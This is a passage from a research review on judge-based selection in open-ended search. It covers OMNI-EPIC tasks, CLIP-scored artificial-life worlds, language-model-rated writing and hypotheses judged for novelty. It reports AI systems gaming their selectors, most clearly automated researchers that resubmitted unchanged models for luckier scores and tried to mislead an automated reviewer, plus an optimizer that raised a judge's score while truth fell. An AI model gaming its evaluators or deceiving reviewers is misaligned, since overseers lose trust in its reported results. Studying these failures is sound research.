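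A low rejection rate could mean that the writer's proposals were good, which is plausible because its prompt also called for interesting tasks. It could also mean that the two models favour the same kinds of tasks and overlook the same flaws. Two consecutive tasks from that run may be an example. In the first, the robot must push a cube into a target zone on a platform, and in the second it must do the same in an arena. Both floors measure 50 by 50 metres, both cubes are 2 metres wide and weigh 5 kilograms, and both zones have a radius of 3 metres. The main differences are where the robot starts, how the reward is calculated and when the attempt ends. The second task may be a deliberate retry, because the system revises tasks that the robot fails. Otherwise, it is the kind of variation that a model of interestingness was supposed to remove.

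The evidence that the tasks were interesting is partly circular. Faldor and colleagues introduce a measure of progress that counts tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard, that the robot eventually solves, and that a foundation model rates as interesting compared with earlier ones. OMNI-EPIC scored significantly higher than a version without the models of interestingness, and its count kept rising throughout the runs. Faldor and colleagues call this result a new high watermark for the field. But we should expect a system that selects tasks using a foundation model's ratings to score well when another foundation model rates those tasks.

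The other measure, which uses no such judge, places each task description and its code on a two-dimensional grid according to their wording and counts the filled cells. OMNI-EPIC again did significantly better than the controls. This is some evidence that the tasks were not all alike, but the measure is itself a hand-written diversity formula.

People did check one other selector, the automatic test of whether a robot has completed its task. Fifty participants judged the robots' success and agreed with the test 72.7 per cent of the time. Faldor and colleagues argue that this test is less open to gaming than the reward, because the robot doesn't learn from it. That holds for the robot, but the test also determines which tasks the archive records as learned. When a robot fails, the language model component that wrote the test may simplify the world or change the reward and let the robot try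 again. Candidates adapt to a selector more directly here than anywhere else in OMNI-EPIC.

The published code shows how loose such a test can be. One task tells the robot to knock over a tower until no block rests on another. The program reports success if the highest block is at most one metre above the lowest, but the blocks are one metre tall, so blocks stacked two high can pass. Another task, from a longer run in which no robot trained, tells the robot to pick up bricks, metal and planks at a construction site and put them in the right bins. The code counts a piece as picked up when the robot touches it, and as placed when the piece touches its bin, which is a solid box that nothing could go into. The description therefore makes the task sound more interesting than it is in the simulator.

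### Simulations scored by CLIP

*Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (Kumar, Lu and colleagues, 2024) applied much more optimization pressure. Its method searches for the rules of small artificial worlds, such as flocks of simulated birds (Boids), coloured particles that attract and repel one another (Particle Life), and a smooth version of the grid-based Game of Life (Lenia). It renders each world as images and uses the encoder CLIP to turn them into lists of numbers, rather than asking a model whether the world is interesting. It then uses these numbers to search for images that match a prompt, a world that keeps changing, or a varied collection of worlds.

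For a world that keeps changing, the score is

average over times t of [ the highest similarity between the image at t and any earlier image ],

and lower is better. If an image has a similarity of 0.9 to the first image and 0.6 to the second, it counts as 0.9. A world that returns to an earlier state gets a 1 at that point. This is novelty search again, with CLIP's numbers as the behaviour descriptor. Kumar and colleagues argue that novelty in CLIP's space will also be novelty to a human observer, because the two represent images in related ways. Everything depends on how well that relation survives the search.

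| What the search looked for | What it could change | Amount of search |
|---|---|---|
| An image matching one prompt | Settings of Lenia, Boids or Particle Life | 160,000 simulations per prompt |
| Images matching a series of prompts | All weights of a neural network that updates a grid | 1,000,000 steps of gradient descent |
| A world that keeps changing | Nothing, since it tried every rule on a fixed list | 262,144 rules, each from 256 starting grids |
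| A varied collection | Settings of Lenia or Boids | 3.2 million new candidates for 8,192 places |

The third search also filters a fixed set of options. It covers all relatives of the Game of Life in which a cell's next state depends only on its current state and on how many of its eight neighbours are alive. Each rule is defined by 18 yes-or-no choices, so there are 2¹⁸ rules. The Game of Life, which people have admired since 1970, ranked in the top 5 per cent. This is a useful independent check, because the game's reputation does not depend on CLIP, but it is coarse, because the top 5 per cent contains about 13,000 rules and thousands of them could have scored higher. Kumar and colleagues say, judging by eye, that the top rules produce patterns between order and chaos.

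In the other three searches, the candidates adapt to CLIP. The second search can even follow CLIP's gradients, which show how to change each weight to raise the score. Kumar and colleagues still show recognizable results, and one of the worlds found for a series of prompts also worked from a different starting state. But CLIP can be exploited. Gupta, Pandya and colleagues later got high scores from an open version of it with a few hundred coloured dots.

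The most likely protection is that the candidates have limited freedom. The dots came from a search that could set any colour value in the picture independently, whereas a rule for birds or particles has to produce the whole picture through their movements. Kumar and colleagues seem to rely on this. They left neural-network grids out of the search for worlds that keep changing because they suspected that such grids were too expressive and might yield no meaningful structure. They also remark that a system free to set every pixel of a video would be useless for studying emergence. Limited freedom also has a drawback, because when a search failed to match its prompt, they often attributed the failure to a world too limited to produce the image.

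They compared encoders only in the search for a varied collection, where they replaced CLIP with DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, and then with raw pixels. CLIP's collection looked slightly better to them than DINOv2's, and both looked better than the one from pixels. But each encoder selected its own collection, so none was used to check another's selections. To look for gaming, they could have scored CLIP's winners with DINOv2 or shown them to people who didn't know CLIP's scores, but they report neither test.

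## Creative writing selected by a language model's ratings

In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (Bradley et al., 2023), one language model wrote short pieces, and a second rated them and sorted them into a MAP-Elites archive. People then read some of the winning pieces without seeing the ratings. Their opinions broadly matched the second model's ratings, except on the pieces it had rated highest.

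### Writing, rating and sorting

The main experiments covered three tasks. In one, the system wrote opinions about eating vegetables and sorted them from negative to positive. In the other two, it wrote very short stories about a suspicious spy and a rich politician, and sorted them either from horror to romance or by whether they ended happily or tragically. Each run produced 2,000 texts in these steps:

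1. The program puts three texts into a prompt as examples, and a model with 13 billion parameters writes another text like them.
2. A model with 70 billion parameters answers a yes-or-no question about the new text's quality. The more probable "yes" is compared with "no", the closer the score is to 1.
3. The larger model also chooses between two labels, such as "horror" and "romance". Their relative probability places the text in one of 20 bins.
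4. The text competes for its bin under the usual MAP-Elites rule.

This comes to about 100 candidates per bin, far more selection than OMNI-EPIC's filter applied.

The bins are uneven. Two cover the middle of the scale, from 0.2 to 0.8, while 14 cover the top and bottom 5 per cent. Texts in neighbouring bins may therefore differ mainly in how certain the model is about the label. Bradley and colleagues chose this layout because the model's probabilities don't change evenly as a text becomes more positive or more romantic. The uneven bins worked better than equal bins for opinions but gave a lower QD-score for horror and romance.

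The question about quality also varied. The prompt for stories described a good story as having good flow, an interesting plot, and no repeated sentences, titles or web addresses. For opinions, the only criterion for quality was whether the text was closely related to the topic of someone explaining whether they like vegetables and plant-based foods.

The search found texts that met this description but had few other merits. After 1,900 rounds, one opinion with a score of 0.99 said three times in a row that at a restaurant the speaker would rather eat vegetables than meat. It used the phrase "vegetables and plant-based foods" five times. Another opinion alternated between liking vegetables and not liking them. Both are on topic, so "yes" is a correct answer, and rating them again would not fix the problem. Because the writing model imitates its examples, a repetitive text in the archive tends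 to produce more repetitive texts.

Even when the question is sensible, an adequate story and an excellent one both deserve a "yes", so the difference between ratings of 0.990 and 0.999 mostly reflects the model's certainty in that answer. The fooling images exploited a classifier's confidence in the same way.

### What the human readers found

The human study covered five texts from each of 28 experiments. Six annotators took part, and two of them read each text independently, which gave 280 annotations. They rated each text's quality from 1 to 5, considering flow, plot, repetition and fit to the topic, and assigned it one of three labels, such as positive, negative or neither.

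Across the whole range, texts that the model rated higher also got higher ratings from people. But among the highest-scored texts, roughly 0.995 to 1, the two ratings were uncorrelated. Bradley and colleagues suspect that the search had found features that raised the model's rating without improving the text. The lack of correlation at the top matters more than the agreement elsewhere, because a MAP-Elites archive replaces a text only with one that scores higher. As a run continues, more of the comparisons are between texts whose scores no longer indicate which one readers prefer.

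The evidence for this is only suggestive. There were 140 texts, so each range of scores contained few. The two annotators differed by 0.9 points on average, and noise of that size could hide a weak relationship within such a narrow range. The annotators didn't know which method had produced a text, but they were not typical readers, since they were co-authors of the paper or selected colleagues.

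The model's diversity labels matched human judgement better than its quality ratings did. The model agreed with a human annotator 73 per cent of the time on average, as often as the two annotators agreed with each other. Where the annotators agreed, the model matched them in 82 per cent of cases, rising to 95 per cent where neither had chosen the neutral label. The model was thus fairly reliable at telling a horror story from a romance, which is easier than telling a good story from a very good one.

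To compare whole sets of texts, Bradley and colleagues calculated a human QD-score. They averaged the human quality ratings for each of the three labels, added the averages and divided by 15, the highest possible total. If the positive texts average 4, the neutral ones 3 and the negative ones 5, the score is 12/15, or 0.8. Without any neutral texts, the score would drop to 0.6. The table gives averages over the three tasks, so each row represents 15 texts.

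| Method | Human quality rating | Human QD-score |
|---|---|---|
| No search, same three examples every time | 4.13 | 0.767 |
| No search, examples in shuffled order | 3.50 | 0.696 |
| Search that keeps every text | 3.30 | 0.606 |
| Search that keeps the 100 highest-rated texts | 3.53 | 0.650 |
| Quality-diversity search | 3.90 | 0.772 |

Quality-diversity search had a significantly higher QD-score than every other method here when the model rated the texts. When people rated them, it scored about the same as prompting the writing model with three fixed examples, and the texts from the fixed examples were better on average. This may be partly because people had written the three examples, and the writing model sometimes copied whole passages from them. The figures are also very noisy. Shuffling the order of the examples lowered the average rating by 0.63 points, more than the gap between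 quality-diversity search and any other method in the table.

Human ratings and the rating model's QD-score also disagreed in a test with larger writing models. On the horror and romance task, human quality ratings rose from 3.43 with the 13-billion-parameter model to 3.60 with 30 billion and 4.03 with 70 billion. But the 70-billion-parameter runs ended with the lowest QD-score of the three, so anyone choosing a model by that score would have rejected the one whose writing people rated highest.

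### Embedding similarity as the selector

For the opinion task, Bradley and colleagues also tried an embedding model as the selector. Such a model encodes text much as CLIP does and doesn't answer questions. It scored each text's quality by its similarity to the query "An opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods". It assigned each text to a bin using two further queries, one for a positive opinion and one for a negative opinion.

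The highest-scoring texts came to resemble the query itself. This is predictable, since repeating the query is about as close as a text can get to it, while an actual opinion contains reasons and details that the query lacks.

The comparison used four versions of the search, some starting from human-written texts and others from texts the model had written without examples. The standard version chose new examples for every prompt, while a slower version replaced one of the three examples at a time. The table shows the mean quality ratings given by humans.

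| Version of the search | Embedding similarity | Language model's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, no human-written texts | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Standard, human-written texts | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| One example at a time, no human-written texts | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| One example at a time, human-written texts | 2.3 | 3.7 |

The language model's ratings led to better texts in all four comparisons. Each figure comes from only five texts on a single topic, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The two selectors had very different results even though both mainly measured relevance. However, the question given to the language model also asked for an explanation of the speaker's preferences, which a copy of the query doesn't provide.

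### Starting from texts that people wrote

The human-written starting texts, or *seed texts*, made a large difference in most cases. Each task had three; the opinion seeds, for instance, were one in favour of vegetables, one against and one with no opinion. With the standard version of the search, the human QD-score averaged 0.772 when runs began from seed texts and 0.383 when they didn't. The table gives the human quality ratings behind this comparison and those for the slower version.

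| Task | Standard, no seeds | Standard, seeds | One at a time, no seeds | One at a time, seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions | 1.7 | 3.2 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Stories, horror to romance | 1.4 | 3.7 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Stories, tragic to happy | 3.6 | 4.8 | 2.6 | 4.2 |

Seeds helped in five of the six comparisons. The exception was the opinion search that replaced one example at a time. It had the highest rating of any opinion search, so seeds aren't always necessary.

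Early texts from unseeded runs often contained web addresses, titles or pieces of the prompt. In the standard opinion search, phrases such as "Here is a random opinion piece" appeared in all five texts that people read. Some of these defects became rarer as the search went on, but others survived because the rating model accepted them. The model's QD-scores for seeded and unseeded runs had overlapping confidence intervals, so its ratings largely failed to reflect a difference that was obvious to readers.

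A result from mathematics training may help explain why seeds work. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) found in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* that a model first exploits the flaw with the highest product of two rates, how often the model already produces the flaw and how often the judge accepts it. Seeds lower the first rate, because a writer imitating clean prose rarely adds a web address, but they don't change the second. This fits the later rounds of the seeded opinion search, in which repetitive phrases still appeared.

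Another way to restrict the candidates is to reject those that fail a minimum condition, as in minimal criteria novelty search. Bradley and colleagues tried this by adding a quality threshold of 0.8 to a novelty search over the same bins. But the quality score came from the same rating model, so any text that the model wrongly scored above the threshold would still pass. A rule that doesn't depend on the model would be more useful here. For example, a short program that rejects near-identical sentences would have rejected the restaurant text, although a search might then repeat the idea in different words.

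### Learning from people which differences matter

The bins are also limited, because the model sorts texts only by the difference named in its prompt. When Bradley and colleagues sorted stories by whether the spy or the politician was the hero, many of the stories neglected how the two interacted. Most writers would care about that interaction, but the selector did not reward it.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, learn the descriptor from human judgements. A person looks at three outputs and decides whether the second or the third is more similar to the first. The program then adjusts a projection that turns each output into a few numbers, using the loss

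max(0, m + D(similar pair) − D(dissimilar pair)),

where D is the distance between two outputs after projection and m is a margin. If m is 1 and the similar pair lies 0.5 apart and the dissimilar pair 2 apart, the loss is 0 and nothing changes. If the distances are the other way round, the loss is 2.5, and the program moves the similar pair together and the dissimilar pair apart.

The search begins with crude outputs, so a descriptor learned from them may not suit the better ones that come later. Ding and colleagues therefore collect new judgements from the archive during the search and update the projection. They tested this on a simulated robot arm, with a program in place of the human judge. Counting everything found during the search, the QD-score was 54.5 when the descriptor was learned once at the start, 72.5 when it was updated, and 74.8 with the exact descriptor. The final archive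 scored only 56.4 with the updated descriptor, against 74.8 with the exact one, so the learned descriptor had discarded some good candidates found during the search. In a maze task, updating helped the search overall but not the QD-score of the final archive.

For pictures, Ding and colleagues used a similarity model, trained on human judgements, instead of live annotators. In a blind study with 50 people, participants preferred the resulting set of pictures in 58.4 per cent of answers and the highest-scoring pictures from ordinary random generation in 31.9 per cent. However, the method learned only its measure of diversity from people. CLIP still scored quality, so the method could repair a badly chosen descriptor but would not correct CLIP's mistakes about which pictures are good.

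In *Diversity from Human Feedback*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2023) also learned a descriptor from people and combined it with MAP-Elites. Their archives were more diverse by human standards than those built on descriptors learned from the data alone, but neither team worked with text.

### Better judges

The rating model, like others of its time, was weak by current standards. *Fabula* (2026), which describes a writing assistant developed with authors, cites earlier research showing that the language models of late 2023 couldn't apply tests designed for creative writing. An obvious response to this weakness is to use a better judge.

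Bradley and colleagues had GPT-4 both write and rate poems in five genres and five tones. Its ratings of the same poem never varied by more than a point, so they contained little random error. But consistent ratings can still be biased, and in most genres the higher-rated poems tended to be longer. One limerick with the usual single five-line verse got 7 out of 10, while another with several verses got 9. The human study didn't include the poems.

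They also added worked examples to the prompt that asked about a story's genre. With eight examples, people's ratings of story quality rose from 3.43 to 4.03, but agreement between the model and people on genre fell from 80 to 57 per cent.

A more direct approach is to train the judge on readers' choices. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) contains 43,827 pairs of Reddit stories for training and 2,480 for testing, each with a human preference. The best off-the-shelf judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, matched the human preference on 73 per cent of the test pairs, and trained reward models reached 78 per cent. In an online study, the trained models' rankings also matched human preferences on new stories written by language models. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) proposes a reward model that explains its verdicts. Developers could inspect these explanations, but a search would still optimize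 the verdict.

Agreement figures like these describe stories that nobody had optimized against the judge, and even then they may not hold on a larger sample. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a software project in which developers tuned a judge's prompt until it agreed with human labels 80 per cent of the time on 15 directories. On the full set of 54 repositories, agreement was 51.9 per cent. An optimizer in the same project also found which keywords a judge favoured and wrapped every answer in them.

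### Current judges and the text they reward

Studies from 2025 and 2026 disagree about how well language-model judges work as training signals for creative text. *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (2025) reports favourable results from reinforcement learning on a judge's pass-or-fail verdicts. The trained model had "excellence rates" of 92.4, 96.6 and 95.0 per cent on three evaluation metrics, ahead of several much larger models. Both real improvement and gaming would produce high rates after training, so the rates need to be compared with the ratings of human readers who apply the same criteria. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) makes this comparison for essays. A model repeatedly revises an essay to satisfy an evaluator, people rate the versions using the evaluator's instructions, and any growing gap between the scores counts as gaming. The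 2023 opinion task didn't use matching criteria, since its human readers considered repetition, which the question given to the model didn't cover.

The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026) reports that the German researcher Christoph Heilig found that OpenAI's GPT models consistently gave higher ratings to "pseudo-literary" nonsense, even with their reasoning features switched on. A search that used these ratings could raise its scores just by drifting from plain prose towards such nonsense.

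Judges might also prefer text like their own. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) tested whether the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, and makes its writing more predictable, also makes it prefer predictable stories. The training barely had this effect. But when asked which of two stories was more creative, every trained judge failed a basic competence check that the raw models passed. This matters because someone building a selector for fiction would probably use the word "creative" in the prompt.

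*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) provides the clearest measurement of a preference for machine prose, in this case in academic writing. Judges compared sections of real papers with versions written by GPT-5.6 or Opus 4.8, and preferred the model's version in 63.5 to 84.6 per cent of cases, depending on the writer and the judge's set-up. Training against such a judge would push a writing model further from the experts it was supposed to learn from. The study then adjusted the scoring rubrics on a training set of expert sections until the human originals scored higher, and the originals also scored higher on papers held back for testing. This corrects the ranking of existing texts, but a model trained against the new rubrics may learn whatever features they use to identify expert writing. Only fresh human comparisons could show whether its prose had also improved.

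## Research hypotheses optimized for a judge of novelty

Studies of creative writing can only compare a judge's ratings with readers' opinions, because a story has no correct answer. A research hypothesis can be right or wrong, but finding out usually takes an experiment. Systems that generate hypotheses therefore often select them by a language model's ratings of novelty and quality, before anyone has tested them.

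In *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, Yang and Shi (2026) limited their hypotheses to subjects where other researchers had already run every relevant experiment. They could therefore optimize a generator for an LLM judge's score and then count how many of its hypotheses were true. They also pre-registered their main tests, writing down beforehand what result would count as success.

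### Hypotheses with known answers

NAS-Bench-201 is a table of results for small image-recognition networks. Each network repeats a cell with six connections, and each connection carries one of five operations, such as a 3×3 convolution (a filter that combines neighbouring pixels) or "none", which removes the connection. That gives 5⁶ = 15,625 networks, and the table lists the accuracy of each on three image datasets.

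The hypotheses concern how changes to a network interact. One is that setting connection 2 to a 3×3 convolution helps less when connection 0 is missing. To check this, a program takes the 12,500 networks in which connection 2 holds something else and looks up how much the convolution would change their accuracy. It averages the change in accuracy separately for the 2,500 networks without connection 0 and the other 10,000. The claim counts as true if the two averages differ in the stated direction by at least 2 percentage points on all three image sets. The differences are 1.93, 2.73 and 2.57 points, so the claim counts as false because the first falls just short.

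Of the 1,740 possible claims about NAS-Bench-201, 198 (11.4 per cent) are true. A second table, HPOBench, covers 30,000 settings of another kind of neural network. Of the 296 possible claims about it, 41 (13.9 per cent) are true.

### Precision and excess truth

The *precision* of a run is the share of its claims that are true. Precision alone favours obvious claims, so Yang and Shi also measured whether a run's claims were true more often than other language models predicted. A panel of models rated how likely each possible claim was to be true, without seeing the results. The panel never included the model that had generated the hypotheses being scored.

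The researchers then calibrated these ratings against the tables. For example, if only 40 per cent of the claims that the panel rated 60 per cent likely were true, each of those claims would get a calibrated prior of 0.4. With T equal to 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and π for the calibrated prior, the *excess truth* of a run is

R = Σ (T − π).

A true claim with a prior of 0.3 adds 0.7 to R, and a false claim with the same prior subtracts 0.3. A run that picked its claims at random would average about zero.

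A bad run can score well on R. Suppose one run makes ten claims with priors of 0.7, and eight are true. Its R is 8 − 7 = 1. Another run makes ten claims with priors of 0.1, and three are true. Its R is 3 − 1 = 2, so it scores higher even though most of its claims are false. Yang and Shi therefore count a rise in R as an improvement only if precision is at least 0.8 times that of the comparison runs.

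### Evolving a procedure for the judge's score

Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra (Sonnet, Opus and GPT below) generated the hypotheses. The baseline was a single plain prompt for ten hypotheses that the model believed to be true. A longer procedure could add a written strategy, roles such as a critic, a larger pool of drafts and a rule for choosing among them.

Opus served as both the optimizer that proposed such procedures and the judge that scored the results. The judge gave each set of ten hypotheses up to 10 points for novelty and up to 10 for quality, and the optimizer tried to raise that score. It proposed three candidates in each of three rounds, and the researchers tried each candidate in six runs. They evolved the procedure with Sonnet as the generator on NAS-Bench-201, then applied it unchanged to the other generators and to HPOBench.

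For each generator, the table compares 24 new runs of the evolved procedure with 24 runs of the plain prompt. The score changes come from a later round of judging, which covered all six pairs.

| Benchmark and generator | Precision, plain prompt | Precision, evolved procedure | Change in Opus's total score | Change in GPT's novelty score | Change in GPT's quality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
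| NAS-Bench-201, Sonnet | 79 per cent | 43 per cent | +0.67 | +0.83 | −0.79 |
| NAS-Bench-201, Opus | 87 per cent | 28 per cent | +0.62 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| NAS-Bench-201, GPT | 69 per cent | 26 per cent | +0.67 | +1.08 | −0.75 |
| HPOBench, Sonnet | 82 per cent | 43 per cent | +1.42 | +0.88 | −0.58 |
| HPOBench, Opus | 90 per cent | 42 per cent | +1.92 | +0.88 | −0.54 |
| HPOBench, GPT | 89 per cent | 35 per cent | +0.46 | +0.88 | −0.54 |

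The judge, Opus, gave higher scores in all six comparisons, while precision fell by 46 to 68 per cent of its original value. Most of the claims from every generator were then false. The scores rose only slightly, by about half a point to two points on a scale from 2 to 20. In a smaller test on a private table from another field, the judge's score rose from 6.63 to 8.75 while precision fell from 40 to 3 per cent, which is no better than guessing.

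The optimizer did this with at most nine proposed procedures, whereas the search for stories and opinions tried about 100 texts for each bin of its archive. But the optimizer's prompt included the definition of the score, so it could write instructions specifically to raise that score.

### Why judged novelty led away from the truth

Before evolving anything, Yang and Shi compared the judge's ratings with the panel's priors over 72 runs. The judge tended to rate a run's claims as less novel when the panel found them more plausible (correlation −0.58, or −0.74 with an improved version of the priors). The judge's quality ratings rose with the number of true claims (correlation 0.53), so the total score contained some information about truth. But a procedure could also raise its total score by making less plausible claims.

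The evolved procedure did this by banning two kinds of claim "because experts find them obvious": claims about which operation a change replaces, and claims whose condition leaves the changed part unused. These kinds of claim are true most often. On NAS-Bench-201, 27.5 per cent of claims about the replaced operation hold, as do 17.3 per cent of claims whose condition removes another connection, a group somewhat broader than the second banned kind. Only 6.7 per cent of the remaining claims hold, and their share of Sonnet's output rose from 3 to 74 per cent. If Sonnet had chosen at random within each group, this shift alone would have cut its precision from about 24 to 10 per cent.

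The claims also became less accurate within a group. On HPOBench, all the claims from the evolved procedure fell outside the two most reliable groups, and 35 to 43 per cent of them were true, compared with 80 to 96 per cent of the plain prompt's claims of the same kind.

One likely reason is the procedure's selection rule, which favoured claims "where an informed expert could plausibly bet on either direction". If the expert is well calibrated, a generator that followed this rule closely would get at most about half of its claims right, and fewer if there may be no effect. This resembles the causal kind of Goodhart's law, because the optimizer raised the score by making the claims less plausible, which also made them less often true.

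### What a second judge saw

Opus still gave the evolved sets of hypotheses significantly higher totals in four of the six comparisons when the researchers removed the one-sentence explanation that came with each hypothesis, and the gain always came from novelty. The researchers' evolved strategy specified what the explanations should contain, so with them included, Opus might have scored the evolved hypotheses higher because of how they were written up.

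They also gave the original prompt to GPT, which rated the evolved sets as more novel but lower in quality in all six comparisons, so its total rose by at most 0.33 points. Its novelty scores hardly varied. It gave 2 out of 10 to 134 of the 144 plain sets and 3 out of 10 to 137 of the 144 evolved ones.

A second judge would have revealed a problem if someone had looked at quality separately from novelty. Adding the two ratings together hid the fall in quality. Averaging the two judges' novelty ratings wouldn't have helped, because both judges rated the less accurate hypotheses as more novel.

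Scores for single runs were also unreliable. Opus judged the same runs twice with the same prompt, and the correlation between the two totals ranged from −0.22 to 0.62 among runs with the same generator and procedure. Only averages over many runs were reproducible, so a system that kept the highest-scoring run would have chosen it largely by chance.

Excess truth would not have revealed the failure in two cases. For Sonnet and GPT on NAS-Bench-201, R rose by 0.88 and 1.04 while precision fell sharply, much as in the worked example. Counting the true claims revealed the failure in every case.

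All this evidence comes from one evolved procedure and one run of the optimizer, reported in a preprint. Opus was both the judge and the optimizer, and was also a panel member when it was not the generator. The hypotheses are much narrower than ordinary research ideas. Yang and Shi conclude that optimizing for a judge can reduce precision, but that they can't tell from their study how often it does.

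### Drafting 30 claims and keeping ten

The same optimizer did better when its target depended on the tables. This time, it was rewarded for claims that were true and that the panel had rated less than 50 per cent likely. It found a two-step procedure in which Sonnet drafts 30 claims and then, in a separate call, keeps ten that it considers at least 55 per cent likely but expects other models to rate below 50.

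In 24 new runs on NAS-Bench-201, this procedure raised R by 1.77 per run over the plain prompt, and precision rose from 79 to 83 per cent. The larger pool of drafts does not explain the gain, because ten claims picked at random from the same pools would have given an average R of 1.32, compared with 2.87 for the claims Sonnet picked. When the researchers told Sonnet to keep the ten claims most likely to be true, R was 0.91.

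It's unclear whether Sonnet follows the rule as written. When the researchers asked it separately for probabilities, it gave a probability of at least 55 per cent for only 27 per cent of the claims it had kept, but for 45 per cent of those it had dropped.

The gain also depends on a few claims that recur across runs. Only 93 of the 240 claims the procedure kept were distinct. Without the ten claims that contributed most, the advantage shrinks to 0.07 over the first batch of plain-prompt runs, but is still 0.48 over a later batch. The largest contribution came from avoiding a single false claim, the near miss about connections 2 and 0 described above. The plain prompt often produces this claim, which has a calibrated prior of 0.97. If Sonnet's own prior replaces the panel's, the gain is no longer significant once the analysis allows for recurring claims. Yang and Shi tested the full procedure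 only with Sonnet and only on this benchmark.

The measure of surprise was also flawed, even though the truth of each claim was known exactly. At first, each panel member gave only the probability that a change has a higher effect under the stated condition. The researchers treated the remainder as the probability of a lower effect, although it included the chance of no consistent difference. If a panel member's probabilities were 20 per cent for a higher effect, 15 per cent for a lower one and 65 per cent for no consistent difference, a claim of a lower effect got a prior of 80 per cent instead of 15. As a result, no true claim of a lower effect counted as surprising, and such claims made up more than half of all true claims.

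Under this score, showing 100 measured results to Opus before it made proposals seemed to double its surprising true claims on NAS-Bench-201, from 1.08 to 2.12 per run. Almost all of the gain came from a shift towards claims of a higher effect, the only claims that could earn credit. Measured results appeared to help in three pre-registered stages before an outside audit found the error. Pre-registration stops researchers from adjusting a measure after they see the results, but it doesn't correct a measure that was wrong from the start. With the same panel and a corrected score, the gain disappeared.

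### Novelty as a pass mark

A system can also require ideas to be judged novel before it accepts them, while optimizing for something else. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to run automated researchers that try to correct known faults in small language models. Each automated researcher writes a short paper proposing a training method, then trains the model with it for about 30 minutes. An evaluator measures how much of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score the method closes on each of three to five benchmarks. The final score is the geometric mean of these results, so a method scores zero if there is even one benchmark on which it brings no improvement.

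For two of the faults, Chen and colleagues repeated the search with a filter. The faults were sycophancy, here meaning giving in to a user's mistaken belief, and power seeking, meaning taking covert or harmful actions for an unnecessary advantage. Claude Sonnet 5 searched the web and rated how surprising each proposed method was on a scale from 1 to 100. Only methods rated above 60 could proceed to training. The scale places most solid, publishable work between 41 and 60, so the filter would reject most such work. The search still optimized the benchmark score.

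| | Sycophancy | Power seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Judged novelty of the best method, no filter | 39 | 42 |
| Judged novelty of the best method, with filter | 64 | 66 |
| Judged novelty of human ideas | 36 | 41 |
| Benchmark score with the filter | higher | about the same |
| Safety in a separate audit with the filter | worse | much better |

The audit used Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The new method was only slightly safer than the untrained model on sycophancy. One filtered search for each fault isn't enough to show whether novelty helps in general.

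Measured performance was an imperfect proxy too. In the sycophancy experiment, the filtered search found a method with a higher benchmark score that did worse in the audit. In another experiment, a search optimized a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the material it is processing. The winning method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap to a perfect score on that benchmark. On a second benchmark it closed 2.0 per cent of the gap, and on a third it made the model worse, widening the gap by 11.9 per cent.

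A pass mark limits what a search can gain from the novelty judge's mistakes. A method rated 61 passes just as one rated 95 does, so once a method has passed, the search gains nothing by adding more of whatever the judge overrates. The winners' novelty scores, only a few points above 60, are consistent with this. In Yang and Shi's experiment, by contrast, every extra point counted towards the objective.

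Unlimited resubmission weakens this protection. An automated researcher lost only one iteration when a proposal was rejected, and it could try again as often as time allowed. Suppose a conventional method deserves a rating of 50, and the judge's ratings vary with a standard deviation of 5. The method passes 2.3 per cent of the time. It has a 50 per cent chance of passing at least once in 30 independent submissions, and a 90 per cent chance in 100. A system could also reword the proposal until it sounded surprising, which would work even on a judge that always gave the same text the same rating.

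Chen and colleagues found similar behaviour elsewhere in their study, identifying cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26, automated researchers resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a better score, which one of them described as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In eight, they tried to mislead the automated reviewer that had to approve their plans. One lucky resubmission reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none of the cheating attempts became a reported method.

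The harm from a wrongly admitted proposal depends on the next step. A conventional method that wrongly passed the novelty filter still had to improve the benchmark scores, so the mistake wasted at most a training run. Yang and Shi's evolved procedure had no such step after the judge. Using judged novelty as a threshold therefore seems safer than optimizing for it, even with unlimited resubmission, as long as a separate measurement decides what the system keeps. The threshold would offer little protection in a system that published every proposal that passed.

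### Ideas before and after someone carries them out

Most research ideas can only be tested by carrying them out. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers, each to carry out one randomly assigned idea for a new way of prompting language models. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the other 24. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on experiments and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from. Expert reviewers in an earlier study had rated proposals for the same ideas.

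| Average rating, out of 10 | Human ideas, proposal | Human ideas, finished paper | AI ideas, proposal | AI ideas, finished paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

As proposals, the AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four ratings. Their scores fell significantly more when the finished papers were rated. The papers based on AI ideas averaged lower than those based on human ideas on every rating, but with only 43 projects this difference was not significant.

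Luck in the first ratings is an unlikely explanation, because the study assigned ideas at random instead of choosing the highest-rated ones. Reviewers of proposals often assumed that the method would work. Once they had results, they noticed weak baselines, heavy use of computing power and small improvements. Some proposals were also too ambitious for the time available. Six of the AI ideas included evaluation by people, such as native speakers of several languages, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring. None of the human ideas needed that change, but leaving out those six ideas did not alter the conclusions.

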